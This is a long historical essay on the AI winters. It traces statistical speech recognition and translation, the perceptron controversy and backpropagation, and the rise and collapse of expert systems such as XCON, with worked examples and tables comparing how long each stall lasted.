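Suppose the program has recognised "the price of" and can't tell whether the next word is "coal" or "goal". The recording fits "goal" slightly better, but in the text collection "price of" occurs 10,000 times, followed by "coal" 50 times and by "goal" once. These counts are invented. Real sound probabilities are very small, but only their ratio matters.

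| | the price of coal | the price of goal |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the sounds, given the words | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Probability of the last word after "price of" | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| Product | 0.0001 | 0.000003 |

The program chooses "coal", which comes out about 33 times more probable than "goal" even though the sounds favoured "goal". Garvin had to write a rule and assign codes to get "coal" out of *ugl-*, whereas here the programmers write nothing specific to coal. They still have to reserve a little probability for sequences that never occur in the text, or the program could never recognise a new phrase.

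Pierce had been right that sounds alone were not enough to recognize speech. But he thought a machine would also need something like a native speaker's understanding, and Jelinek's group made a lot of progress with word counts instead.

The statistical method needed a lot of text and computing power, and IBM had both. By the mid-1980s its Tangora system could take dictation with a 5,000-word vocabulary, later 20,000, from a speaker who trained it first and paused between words. At Carnegie Mellon, James Baker had built a recogniser on similar principles by 1975, and HARPY borrowed from it. The method was therefore in use before the funding stopped, and it took another decade to become standard.

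DARPA began funding speech recognition again in 1984, under the Strategic Computing Initiative. It soon required its contractors to test their programs on the same recordings, which answered Pierce's complaint that nobody could tell progress from showmanship. In 1988 Kai-Fu Lee of Carnegie Mellon completed Sphinx, a statistical system with a vocabulary of 997 words. It recognised 94% of the words spoken by people whose voices were not in its training data, with about 60 possible next words at each point. The unfamiliar speakers and the larger number of possible next words both made this task harder than HARPY's, although HARPY was scored on whole sentences rather than words.

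### From speech to translation

Members of IBM's speech group then applied the same formula to translation. They treated a French sentence as if it were a distorted recording of an English one, and looked for the English sentence E with the largest value of P(F | E) × P(E). They could estimate P(E) from English text as before. To estimate P(F | E), they needed the same sentences in both languages, which they took from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament. Canada's bilingualism had earlier led to funding for METEO's rules, which the IBM method did not use.

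The program had to infer which words correspond from the sentence pairs. For example, it might be given two pairs, *la maison* / "the house" and *la fleur* / "the flower". At first it treats every match within a pair as equally likely. But *la* appears with "the" in both pairs and with "house" in only one, so after the first round of counting, "the" is a better match for *la* than for *maison*. This makes "house" the more likely match for *maison*. The probability that "house" becomes *maison* starts at 50%, the same as for *la*, rises to 57% after the second round, and keeps rising with each further round.

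Peter Brown and colleagues published the results in 1990 as *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*. With a vocabulary of 1,000 English words, the system produced acceptable translations for 48% of 73 test sentences. In DARPA's 1993 tests, judges scored IBM's system slightly higher than Systran for fluency (0.58 against 0.54) but lower for how much of the meaning it preserved (0.67 against 0.74).

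Hutchins (2010), in *Machine Translation*, dates the field's adoption of statistical methods to the 1990s and links it to the growing supply of bilingual text. In 2005, Google's statistical system came first for both Arabic and Chinese in tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, far ahead of Systran. Neural networks replaced the statistical systems about ten years later.

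The idea was already old in 1990. Warren Weaver, the mathematician whose 1949 memorandum started American research on machine translation, had suggested treating translation as a statistical problem, somewhat like breaking a code. Brown and his colleagues pointed out that researchers had dropped this approach when computers had a tiny fraction of their later power. A new paradigm ended the stall in translation, but only after faster computers and digital text made the old proposal practical.

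### How long the gap lasted

The answer depends on what counts as the end, so the table applies three rules. For translation, it counts from the ALPAC report in 1966, and for speech, from 1976, when DARPA's programme ended.

| The gap ends with | Machine translation | Speech recognition |
|---|---|---|
| The first new large funding | Early 1990s in the United States: about 25 years | 1984: 8 years |
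| The first system to beat the old best | 1977 for weather bulletins: 11 years. 2005 for general text: 39 years | 1988: 12 years |
| The first wide use | 1997: 31 years | 1992 for a few spoken words: 16 years. 1997 for dictation: 21 years |

The funding dates apply to the United States. Hutchins says that substantial funding was gone for "some twenty years", but the DARPA-supported revival he describes came in the early 1990s. The gap is shorter, about 16 years, if counted from 1975, when the last American project closed. The gap was also shorter in other countries, and research never stopped in Canada, France and Germany.

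The second rule best matches a capability stall, and it works well for speech because HARPY's score provides a clear benchmark. It is less reliable for translation because nobody ran the systems of 1966 and their successors on the same texts, and the old method kept improving slowly through Systran. The 2005 date therefore marks when a different method clearly won. Somebody who only wanted readable output from unrestricted text would pick an earlier year.

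In 1992 AT&T began using speech recognition to route telephone calls by listening for a handful of words, and in 1997 companies started selling software that could take ordinary dictation. Both came from statistical research. Free translation reached the general public in December 1997, on the AltaVista search site, but it used Systran, a descendant of the rule-based systems that the committee had dismissed 31 years earlier.

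## Neural networks, 1969 to 2012: an abandoned method that returned

Researchers revived machine translation and speech recognition with new methods, whereas neural networks were an abandoned method that they later took up again. Most AI researchers dropped neural networks around 1969, returned to them after 1986, lost interest again after the mid-1990s, and since 2012 have built nearly the whole field on them.

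### What one layer of weights cannot do

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt used money from the US Office of Naval Research (ONR) to build the perceptron, a machine that learned to sort images. The first version had 400 light sensors in a square grid and 512 "association units", each connected to up to 40 sensors through fixed connections. The association units sent signals to eight output units through connections with adjustable strengths, called weights. Each output unit added up its weighted signals and switched on if the total passed a threshold. When an output unit gave a wrong answer, a training rule raised or lowered its weights slightly.

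If some set of weights sorts all the examples correctly, this rule will find one. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) sets out the 1962 proof. The machine makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes along the way, where R is the size of the largest example and γ is the gap between the best dividing line and the nearest example. If R is ten times γ, it makes at most 100 mistakes.

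Sometimes, however, no such weights exist. The standard example is the exclusive-or function, whose output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the two weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*:

- With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the unit must stay off, so *t* is above 0.
- With one input on, the unit must switch on, so *a* and *b* are each above *t*.
- With both inputs on, the unit must stay off, so *a* + *b* is below *t*.

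But if *a* and *b* are each above *t*, their sum is above 2*t*, which is more than *t*. The last condition contradicts the others, so no amount of training can help.

Adding a unit between the inputs and the output, called a hidden unit, solves the problem. In the table, both inputs connect to the output with weight 1. They also feed the hidden unit, which switches on only when both inputs are on and then sends −2 to the output.

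| Inputs | Sent directly | Sent by the hidden unit | Total | Output (threshold 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

A single unit cannot compute exclusive-or, but it can compute 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of two inputs. With four inputs, it can compute only 1,882 of 65,536. J. K. Hawkins described both this limitation and its remedy, hidden units, in a 1961 review, eight years before the book that usually gets the credit. He added that nobody knew how to train the hidden units. The trainer can see an output unit's error because the right answer is known, but there was no known right answer for a hidden unit.

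### What Minsky and Papert proved

In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, the sociologist Mikel Olazaran (1991) used papers and interviews with the people involved to reconstruct the quarrel that followed. Marvin Minsky had known Rosenblatt since they were classmates at the Bronx High School of Science, and the two argued publicly at conferences. After the mathematician Seymour Papert joined Minsky at MIT in 1963, he and Minsky set out to establish what perceptrons could not do, and they published *Perceptrons* in 1969.

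Minsky and Papert assumed that each association unit is connected to only a small part of the grid, since a unit connected to all of it would defeat the purpose of combining simple local observations. They then proved that such a machine cannot determine whether the number of active sensors is odd or even, because at least one unit would have to be connected to the entire grid.

They also proved that it cannot determine whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece. Some long figures in two pieces can be joined by a change at the left end or by a different change at the right end, but making both changes leaves the figure in two pieces again. The original figure must score below the threshold, and each change alone must lift the score above it. Because no unit takes input from both ends, making both changes raises the score by the sum of the two increases, and the machine wrongly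 classifies the figure as connected. This is the exclusive-or problem with the two ends as inputs.

Minsky and Papert stressed that an ordinary computer program can solve both problems easily. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied in 1970 that people can't do these tasks at a glance either. Nobody can see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. In 1962, Rosenblatt himself had listed separating a figure from its background among his most baffling problems.

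### What readers took from it

These proofs all concern machines with a single layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that extending the machines to more layers would be "sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem. Readers nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end.

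In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran attributes this reading to the rise of symbolic AI, which by then had the grants and the authority. Papert complained in 1988 that AI researchers had appropriated *Perceptrons*, more than half of which reported things perceptrons could do. He had also admitted that there was "some hostility" behind the book and that he had worried neural networks were absorbing money and talent.

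*Perceptrons* can't have caused the collapse of neural network research by itself, because most of the field had already left by the time the book was published. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford, which had built a rival machine, turned to signal processing around 1965. The Stanford Research Institute's neural network project ran out of money in 1966, and its staff moved on to the robot Shakey. Only Rosenblatt was still building perceptrons in 1969, and he died in a boating accident two years later.

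Rosenblatt's funding had also been shrinking. Marvin Denicoff, who managed grants at ONR, told Olazaran that his agency could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while DARPA could spend hundreds of thousands or millions. Rosenblatt never won DARPA's support, and according to Denicoff he was failing to attract more money well before *Perceptrons* was published. A colleague at Cornell instead blamed the Mansfield Amendment for the loss of grants that had once reached hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The two accounts don't quite agree on timing, and Olazaran could not establish when the cut came.

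Olazaran argues that Minsky and Papert won because they had stronger allies, not because their case was inherently better. He is right that their theorems did not justify abandoning multilayer networks, but his own interviews show that training such networks was a real technical obstacle. Widrow said that his group had "tried, and tried, and tried" to train a network with two adjustable layers, and that he stopped because they failed. Two former ONR officials doubted that a bigger budget would have made the difference. They were defending their own decisions, but Widrow had no such reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

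### The 1970s under other names

The training rule that Widrow had developed with Marcian Hoff was used in telephone systems and antennas under the name "adaptive filtering". Other researchers modelled memory or the wiring of the brain and published in psychology and neuroscience. Europe was relatively strong in this work, with researchers such as Teuvo Kohonen, David Willshaw and Christoph von der Malsburg. James Lighthill had unintentionally helped it there, because computer modelling of the nervous system was one of the two kinds of research he favoured in his 1973 report.

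Most of these people held university posts, and none had a programme on the scale of DARPA's for symbolic AI. Stephen Grossberg taught at MIT until 1975 and later recalled the "political hostility" of Minsky and Papert. Kunihiko Fukushima worked for Japan's national broadcaster, NHK. Thomas Haigh writes in *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, that neural networks had vanished from AI textbooks in the United States by the 1980s, while many researchers in engineering schools thought of their subject as pattern recognition and had never considered it part of AI.

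### How backpropagation trains hidden units

Backpropagation calculates how much each hidden unit contributed to an error. Rosenblatt used the term in 1962 but had no effective method. His units switched abruptly from off to on, so a small change in a weight usually changed nothing and didn't show whether to raise or lower the weight. The solution was a unit whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve, so that every small change in a weight has a small, calculable effect.

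Suppose the right answer is 1 and the output unit gives 0.62, so the error is 0.38. Multiplying the error by the slope of the unit's curve at that point (0.235) gives an error signal of 0.089. Two hidden units, A and B, feed this output unit, and both are halfway up their own curves, where the slope is 0.25. The error signal for each hidden unit is the output unit's signal multiplied by the weight of the connection between them and by the hidden unit's slope.

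| | Hidden unit A | Hidden unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Current output | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight to the output unit | 2 | −1 |
| Error signal | 0.089 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.044 | 0.089 × (−1) × 0.25 = −0.022 |
| Correction | Produce more | Produce less |

Each weight then changes in proportion to both the signal of the unit it feeds and the input it carries. If both hidden units receive an input of 1 through weights that start at 0, one round with a step size of 5 raises the output from 0.62 to 0.70. In a deeper network, the program repeats the calculation layer by layer, from the output back to the input.

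David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published backpropagation in *Nature* in 1986, and by the end of the decade it was in wide use. David Parker in the United States and Yann LeCun in France had already described similar techniques in 1985. Paul Werbos had worked out an equivalent in the 1970s and suggested using it for neural networks, but persuaded nobody. Rumelhart told Olazaran that as far as he knew, Werbos's work had been "totally hidden".

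The gap therefore continued after a solution existed, because few people were looking for one. If researchers had taken up Werbos's version, the gap might have been much shorter than 17 years, although 1970s computers would still have limited what they could do with it.

### The second lean period

Hinton and his colleagues had answered the 1969 objection, but neural networks did not become the dominant approach in AI. Russell and Norvig's standard textbook of 1995 devoted one of its 27 chapters to them. The first prominent success of neural networks was reading handwritten digits at Bell Labs, the research arm of AT&T, where LeCun worked. The US Postal Service, which wanted to automate postcode reading, supplied training examples. By 1996 NCR was building the technology into its cheque-reading machines. Haigh nevertheless describes neural networks as marginal until the 2010s in his Communications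 of the ACM column.

Depth was part of the trouble. In the worked example, passing back through a hidden unit multiplied the error signal by 0.25, apart from the effect of the weight, and 0.25 is the steepest slope of this curve. With weights of 1, a signal that has passed back through ten layers is at most a millionth of its original size, so the early layers learn almost nothing. Sepp Hochreiter analysed this "vanishing gradient" in 1991, as did Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in 1994.

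Theory also discouraged large networks. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar estimate that, for a network with 10,000 weights, the guarantees known at the time required about 32 million labelled examples, far more than anybody had. Kernel methods, a rival approach in the 1990s, were easier to train and had better guarantees.

A few groups carried on, calling their subject machine learning and later deep learning. Hinton had moved to Toronto, partly because he objected to American computer scientists working on the Reagan administration's missile defence programme. LeCun went to New York University, Bengio worked in Montreal and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Lugano. Their funding came from ordinary academic sources and from companies with a practical problem to solve, such as AT&T. From 2004, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research also funded a small programme led by Hinton.

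### ImageNet, 2012

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and its organisers ran a yearly contest in sorting them into 1,000 categories. Entrants had about 1.2 million pictures for training. A program got five guesses per picture and failed if none was right. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network that failed on 15.3% of the test pictures, compared with 26.2% for the best rival.

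The network's design descended from the Bell Labs digit reader, and the team trained it by backpropagation. It had 60 million adjustable weights in eight layers. Under the rule of thumb that 10,000 weights require 32 million examples, it would have needed about 190 billion. The rule gives the number of examples needed for theory to guarantee good results, but good results turned out to be possible with fewer.

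The team also replaced the S-shaped curve with a unit that outputs zero for negative totals and the total itself for positive ones. Its slope is 1 for positive totals, which eases the vanishing gradient problem. Training took less than a week on two graphics cards designed for video games.

### New ideas, data and computing power

| Gap | New idea | More data | More computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
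| 1969–1986 | Decisive: smooth units and backpropagation | Minor: the 1986 demonstrations used small problems | Helpful: simulating networks had become cheap |
| Mid-1990s–2012 | Helpful: units that keep the error signal alive | Decisive: over a million labelled pictures | Decisive: graphics cards |

The judgements in the table are rough, particularly for the later gap, because nobody ran the 2012 network with the old units on the new data. In the earlier gap, before 1986, there was no generally accepted way of training multilayer networks, so the method stalled technically as well as losing funding. In the later gap, after 1996, neural networks kept reading cheques and gradually improved, but they mainly lacked attention, data and faster machines.

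### Were the winters mathematically necessary?

Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar connect the AI winters to three kinds of formal limit on the methods of the day. A method may be unable to represent the right answer, as with exclusive-or. Finding the right settings may take too much computing. Guaranteeing that the method will work on new cases may require more examples than anyone has. They call a paradigm structurally fragile when at least two of these limits apply at once, given the data and computing power available. They regard such fragility as necessary but not sufficient for a collapse like the historical winters.

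There is good evidence that a proven worst-case limit is not sufficient to stop a method from succeeding. In 1992, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest published a proof that deciding whether a network of just three units can fit a set of examples is NP-complete. AI programs had faced the same worst-case obstacle in the 1970s. The theorem still held in 2012, but neural networks flourished despite it because practical training rarely meets the worst case.

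The "necessary" half is weaker. For the single-layer perceptron, the paper's theorems establish only one of the three limits. The machine could not represent exclusive-or, but its training rule was fast whenever a solution existed, and it needed relatively few examples. A defender could reply that when no solution exists, finding the best available weights is also hard in the worst case. Counting that difficulty would save the claim, but it would make the condition so easy to meet that almost any method would count as fragile, including those behind today's boom. By the paper's own account, its central proposition also reorganises known results and proves no new limit.

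It is more useful on how researchers overcome limits. Its table of barriers lists later "mitigations" because the original theorems are all still true. A single layer can't compute exclusive-or, but researchers got past that by using more layers.

The same paper quotes a formula for how language models improve with size, in which part of a model's prediction error is inversely proportional to the number of weights raised to the power 0.076. A model ten times larger therefore cuts that part by about 16%, and halving it takes a model roughly 9,000 times larger. Under a limit like this, improvement would get steadily more expensive, but spending more on the same method could still help. No amount of spending would let a perceptron compute exclusive-or without a change in its design, so the perceptron is a poor guide to a stall caused by cost.

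### A successor on the margins

When the expert systems market collapsed in 1987, the method that would eventually dominate AI had been in print for a year, and in less noticed forms for longer. It still took another 25 years to take over, so knowing that a successor exists is little help in predicting when it will be ready.

It is also hard to pick out in advance. Two of the most capable people in AI judged multilayer neural networks sterile after studying neural networks for years. In a 1996 textbook, the philosopher Andy Clark named three main approaches to AI: symbolic AI, neural networks and artificial life, in which he included programs that evolve and robots modelled on insects. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, artificial life soon fizzled out as a separate field.

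## The expert systems boom and its collapse

While neural networks were out of favour, most of the money in AI went into programs that applied hand-written rules. By 1985 companies around the world were spending over a billion dollars on AI, mostly on in-house departments, and they wanted expert systems. By the early 1990s most of the specialist suppliers had failed. Thomas Haigh, who denies that there was an AI winter in the 1970s, argues in Communications of the ACM that the real one began with this collapse.

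### Three rules and an inference engine

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds rules of the form "IF these conditions hold, THEN do this". The inference engine is a general program that compares the rules with the facts of a case, applies one that fits, and repeats the process with the changed facts until no rule fits.

Suppose a company builds computers to order and has a system with three rules:

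1. IF an order includes a disk drive but no controller (the circuit board that runs the drive), THEN add a controller.
2. IF a controller has no slot and a cabinet has a free slot, THEN put the controller in that slot.
3. IF a controller has no slot and no cabinet has a free slot, THEN add an empty cabinet.

A customer orders a disk drive and a cabinet whose slots are already full.

| Cycle | Facts at the start | Rule that fits | Change to the facts |
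|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A drive, no controller, a full cabinet | 1 | The order gains a controller |
| 2 | A controller without a slot, no free slots | 3 | The order gains an empty cabinet |
| 3 | A controller without a slot, some free slots | 2 | The controller goes into the new cabinet |
| 4 | Every part has a place | None | The engine stops |

The facts led the engine to apply rule 3 before rule 2, so the programmer didn't have to specify that order. A programmer can therefore add a fourth rule without rewriting the other three, at least while there are only a few rules. The customer can also see from the sequence 1, 3, 2 why the bill includes a second cabinet.

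### How XCON got its rules

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer maker, let customers choose among about 400 components for its VAX computers. A typical order had about 90 components, and about one order in five was incomplete. DEC's staff worked out by hand how the components fitted together. The company had tried and failed several times to automate the job with conventional programs.

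John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not the Drew McDermott of the 1984 panel) took on the problem in December 1978. He spent five or six days learning the basics, read two manuals repeatedly, and wrote a prototype that could handle simple orders. He then showed its output to DEC's specialists. When they found a mistake, he looked for the rule that had caused it and the fault in its conditions, then corrected the rule or split it in two. People who did this work called themselves knowledge engineers. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, whose group had built Dendral and MYCIN, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional.

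DEC called the program XCON, while its designer called it R1. In *R1*, McDermott (1980) counted 772 rules, of which 480 were about configuring computers. The others held general knowledge that the program needed to apply the configuration rules.

XCON avoided the combinatorial explosion that had defeated more general programs. McDermott's 1981 paper *The Formative Years* estimated that the task took about 1,000 steps with an average of three possible paths at each, or roughly 10^477 sequences, far too many to search. XCON hardly searched, because its rules nearly always contained enough knowledge to pick an acceptable next step. It was another narrow success of the kind Lighthill had allowed for.

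Extracting that knowledge was slow because the specialists could not list everything they knew. They noticed gaps when the program made mistakes. For two parts of the task, they swore they had told McDermott everything, but they were wrong. XCON eventually needed about twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic job.

| Date | Rules in XCON | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | About 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
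| September 1979 | About 750 | Five months of corrections |
| Mid-1980 | About 500 | A rewrite that removed duplicates and merged similar rules |
| December 1980 | About 850 | New features and more corrections |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Seven years of use |

Only about 100 of the 350 rules added in late 1980 filled gaps that users had reported. The rest gave XCON new abilities, such as planning where to place the cabinets in the customer's room.

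XCON did well in its formal test in late 1979, when six specialists found 12 mistakes in 50 orders, all easy to fix. DEC's managers then expected it to get at least 90% of orders right, but between May and December 1980 the factories filed problem reports on about 40% of them. About a fifth of the reports were false alarms and another fifth came from data entry errors, so XCON's own errors affected roughly 24% of orders. If each of the 12 mistakes in the test was in a different order, the error rate there was also 24%. The fixes made after the test corrected the cases the specialists had seen, but many similar ones remained. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy, according to Middlesex University's course page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*.

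### What XCON saved

Histories differ on whether XCON saved DEC $40 million a year or $40 million over six years. The yearly figure has better support. Haigh reports that DEC claimed savings of more than $40 million a year from XCON and a related system together, and Middlesex University's page gives $25 million a year for XCON. The six-year figure works out to less than $7 million a year, far below both.

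The six-year figure may be a garbled version of DEC's claim. It could also be a total for the early 1980s, when XCON handled fewer orders, in which case both figures could be right. Either way, the $40 million a year was DEC's own claim about a project it was proud of.

The difference matters because XCON was expensive to run. DEC set up a group of 12 people for it in 1980. By 1989 the company had 59 technical staff maintaining the rules and infrastructure of its internal expert systems, a figure Haigh takes from *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, an account by members of DEC's team. Assuming each of them cost $100,000 a year, the annual bill was $5.9 million. XCON and the related system would have covered that nearly seven times over at $40 million a year, but only barely at $7 million.

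### Start-ups, Japan and DARPA

Almost every textbook and magazine article about expert systems featured XCON as proof that they were worth the money. Start-ups sold software tools, consulting and ready-made systems. The engineer Peter Hart, who had worked on SRI's robot until DARPA's money ran out, recalled that a new company seemed to appear every week. He co-founded one, John McDermott founded another, and Feigenbaum co-founded three. Large companies such as Texas Instruments and Schlumberger set up AI groups.

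In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set aside $850 million for the Fifth Generation project, to build computers that could hold conversations, translate languages, interpret pictures and reason. Feigenbaum campaigned in the United States to present the project as a major economic threat, and called for a national plan he compared to a space shuttle programme. Britain and the European Community responded with programmes of their own, and American companies formed a research consortium, which paid for Cyc, an attempt to write down everyday knowledge for a computer.

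DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, and by 1985 it had spent $100 million on 92 projects at 60 institutions. Its managers promised Congress military applications and chose a self-driving vehicle as a test case. They assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and mainly needed better computers, which the programme also paid for. This closely resembles the assumption behind today's bet on scaling, that better hardware will make a known method much more capable.

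Some specialists thought the claims went beyond what the technology could do. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, blamed the "flamboyant quality" of the terms "artificial intelligence" and "expert systems" for encouraging unrealistic expectations. Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987), in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, described their program for turning astronomers' requests into data for scheduling the telescope. They called it one of "a very few" rule-based expert systems that had ever gone into operation. Although they had an interest in making their achievement look rare, their remark suggests that much of the money had gone into prototypes.

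### Cheap workstations and the Lisp machine

The first part of the industry to collapse sold Lisp machines, computers built to run the programming language Lisp. Many AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, which was suited to handling symbols but ran slowly on ordinary computers. Before adding two values, a computer running Lisp had to check that both were numbers, which could make a simple addition take five times as long. A Lisp machine had circuits that checked and added at the same time. Engineers at MIT designed one in the 1970s, and Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. grew out of their laboratory to sell it. Symbolics charged $70,000 for its first model. Texas Instruments and Xerox also entered the market, where total sales had reached perhaps 7,000 machines by 1988.

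The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987. Workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems had become fast enough to compete, and software firms sold good versions of Lisp for them. Even some desktop computers could run Lisp well. Buyers no longer had a reason to pay for specialized hardware, and an industry worth about half a billion dollars lost most of its customers within about a year.

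The advantage of special circuits was likely to be temporary. Ordinary computers that double in speed every two years close a fivefold gap in less than five years if the special ones don't get faster. Symbolics released faster models, but it had to recover the design costs from a few thousand customers.

The second AI winter is usually dated to 1987 because the market for Lisp machines collapsed that year. An AI group that replaced its Lisp machines with workstations could do everything it had done before, at lower cost. The hardware companies' failures hurt their investors and employees badly and probably damaged AI's reputation, but they are poor evidence that AI programs had stopped improving.

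### Brittle rules and their upkeep

Two other causes of the collapse did involve the method. One was that expert systems were brittle. They worked well on the cases their designers had foreseen but could fail absurdly on others. In the three-rule example, rule 1 adds a controller to any order that has a drive but no controller, even if the customer wants the drive as a spare part.

XCON had almost exactly this fault. In July 1980 a manager at one of DEC's factories complained that it added the missing components to every incomplete order. This shocked McDermott, who had built XCON partly to do that. But the factory normally assembled what it could and asked the customer whether the leftover parts were spares. McDermott and two colleagues made XCON configure such orders both with and without the missing parts, which took less than a month's work and about 50 rules.

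Each repair of this kind took little work, but the rules accumulated. By 1987 DEC was changing about half of XCON's 6,200 rules every year, or roughly a dozen every working day. The program still performed well but was becoming harder to change, and DEC was developing a new rule language for its successor. McDermott had warned in 1981 that adding knowledge piece by piece tends to produce a tangle that people struggle to understand, and he expected XCON to need more than one rewrite.

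DEC could afford this because it sold so many computers. Upkeep costs depend mainly on how many products the rules cover and how often they change, while savings depend on the number of orders. A company with DEC's range of products but a tenth of its orders might have saved $4 million a year but needed nearly as many staff, at a cost of $5.9 million on the assumption above. Companies had bought expert systems to depend less on scarce specialists, but Haigh finds that they then had to hire new specialists to maintain the systems, at wages that the AI boom had pushed up.

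He contrasts this with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. They also began as a disputed idea, became prototypes in company and university laboratories, and reached the market through start-ups, but database companies such as Oracle thrived. One likely reason is that a database company can sell the same program to every customer, whereas each expert system needed its own rules from its own specialists.

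The brittleness of expert systems and the upkeep they required are together the closest 1980s parallel to a scaling stall. Adding rules still improved XCON, but each addition made the next one harder, and few buyers would pay for thousands of rules. XCON could not learn from its mistakes, so people had to make every improvement by hand.

### Missed targets in Washington and Tokyo

At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle. Jack Schwartz, who became head of the agency's computing office that year, dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and cut AI funding severely. He wanted DARPA to back only the most promising technologies, and he didn't think AI was one of them. The agency turned to high-performance computing, especially large numerical calculations.

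The vehicle is a clear case of a missed capability target, since better computers were not enough to make the existing methods work on the schedule DARPA had promised. The wider cuts are less clear evidence, because the Reagan administration was already reducing budgets and a new manager had his own priorities. Some of the money also produced results. Carnegie Mellon's DARPA-funded research on self-driving vehicles became an important foundation for later work, and DART, a military planning program, succeeded in the 1991 Gulf War.

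Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without producing the computers it had planned, which would converse, translate and interpret pictures. Unlike DARPA's vehicle, the project had plenty of time, about a decade, so its failure is better evidence that the goals were beyond the methods of the day.

### When the slump ended

Haigh's next column in Communications of the ACM includes one measure of the slump, combined attendance at AI conferences. Attendance peaked in 1986, fell sharply, reached its lowest point around 1999 and fully recovered in the early 2010s. The decline lasted about 13 years, and the recovery took at least another decade.

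The attendance figures probably exaggerate the loss to research. By 1984 the main American conference was starting to resemble a trade show, so some of the people who stopped coming must have been selling products or looking for them. Two general conferences dominated in 1986, whereas the recovered field was spread across about a dozen specialised ones. Haigh found no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established AI professors left in large numbers. But grants did become harder to get, which meant fewer places for doctoral students and young researchers.

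Chronologies of the second winter differ on when it ended, and they tend not to explain what has to happen for a winter to end.

| End date | What had happened by then | Length from 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Most Lisp machine companies had failed and the Fifth Generation project had closed | 6 years |
| 2000 | Conference attendance had stopped falling | 13 years |
| Early 2010s | Attendance was back at its 1986 level, and a neural network had won the ImageNet contest | About 25 years |

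The 1993 date marks the end of the worst business failures, and 2000 is close to the low point in attendance. Only the last date marks a recovery. Haigh's "two-decade slump", based mainly on mentions of AI in books, is similar in length. The six-year figure is therefore a misleading estimate of how long AI researchers would wait to regain their former popularity, and 20 to 25 years is a better one.

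The Turing Award is a weaker guide to the length of the slump because it tends to come long after the work it honours. Every award from 1995 to 2010 went to people outside AI, but Feigenbaum received his in 1994, seven years after the Lisp machine market collapsed.

None of these dates marks a stall in capabilities across AI. Cheque-reading neural networks and dictation software reached the market in 1996 and 1997, when conference attendance was near its lowest point. Both came largely from outside the expert systems industry.

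## What became of expert systems after the collapse

AI conferences had regained their 1986 attendance by the early 2010s, but no industry selling expert systems returned. Expert systems were a product that start-ups sold, a method (hand-written rules and an inference engine) and an attempt to automate the judgement of specialists. A few researchers also thought that, with enough rules, they would lead to general intelligence. The market, the method and these two goals had different fates after 1987.

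### How many systems survived

Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, used the telephone to trace an important subset of the commercial systems listed in a 1987 catalogue and collected details on each. By 1992 companies had abandoned most of them or let them fall into disuse, while about a third continued to thrive. At a steady rate, about one in five of the remaining systems was lost each year.

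Gill attributed the short lives of most of these systems to managerial problems: users didn't accept them, developers left, companies struggled to move from building a system to maintaining it, or priorities changed. These systems had not missed their technical or economic targets, which suggests that better-run companies could have kept them.

Gill's managerial explanation is only partly convincing. A change of priorities could end any software project, but losing a developer does the most harm when nobody else understands the rules, and expert systems were known to be hard to maintain. Edward Feigenbaum later put the upkeep of DEC's XCON at $2.7 million a year in 1987 dollars. Some of the problems Gill called managerial therefore resulted from using hand-written rules.

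Other surveys give a mixed picture. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 systems in use, and 97% of the papers had appeared since 1986. People were evidently still building expert systems after the Lisp machine market collapsed, but a paper about a working system doesn't show that it was still working five years later. *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, a survey of British organisations, found that expert systems were used very little, and often in routine roles. Gill noted that the market was an order of magnitude smaller than the $4 billion forecasters had predicted.

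### Why the market stayed closed

In 2018 the Computer History Museum invited founders and managers of the old expert-system companies to explain why their industry had disappeared. In the transcript, *AI* (2018), the moderator, Burton Grad, repeatedly brought up the relational database market, which had grown even as individual companies failed.

Several of the founders blamed their managers. Peter Friedland of IntelliCorp thought that a chief executive as gifted as Oracle's Larry Ellison would have saved at least one of the companies. The historian Thomas Haigh replied that the database market would have made somebody a billionaire with or without Ellison. Haigh has the better argument, since hiring a bad manager can ruin one company but is unlikely to explain the failure of a whole industry. Paul Harmon, who had edited a trade newsletter on expert systems, added that the vendors of cheap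 tools for personal computers declined at about the same time as the companies founded by academics.

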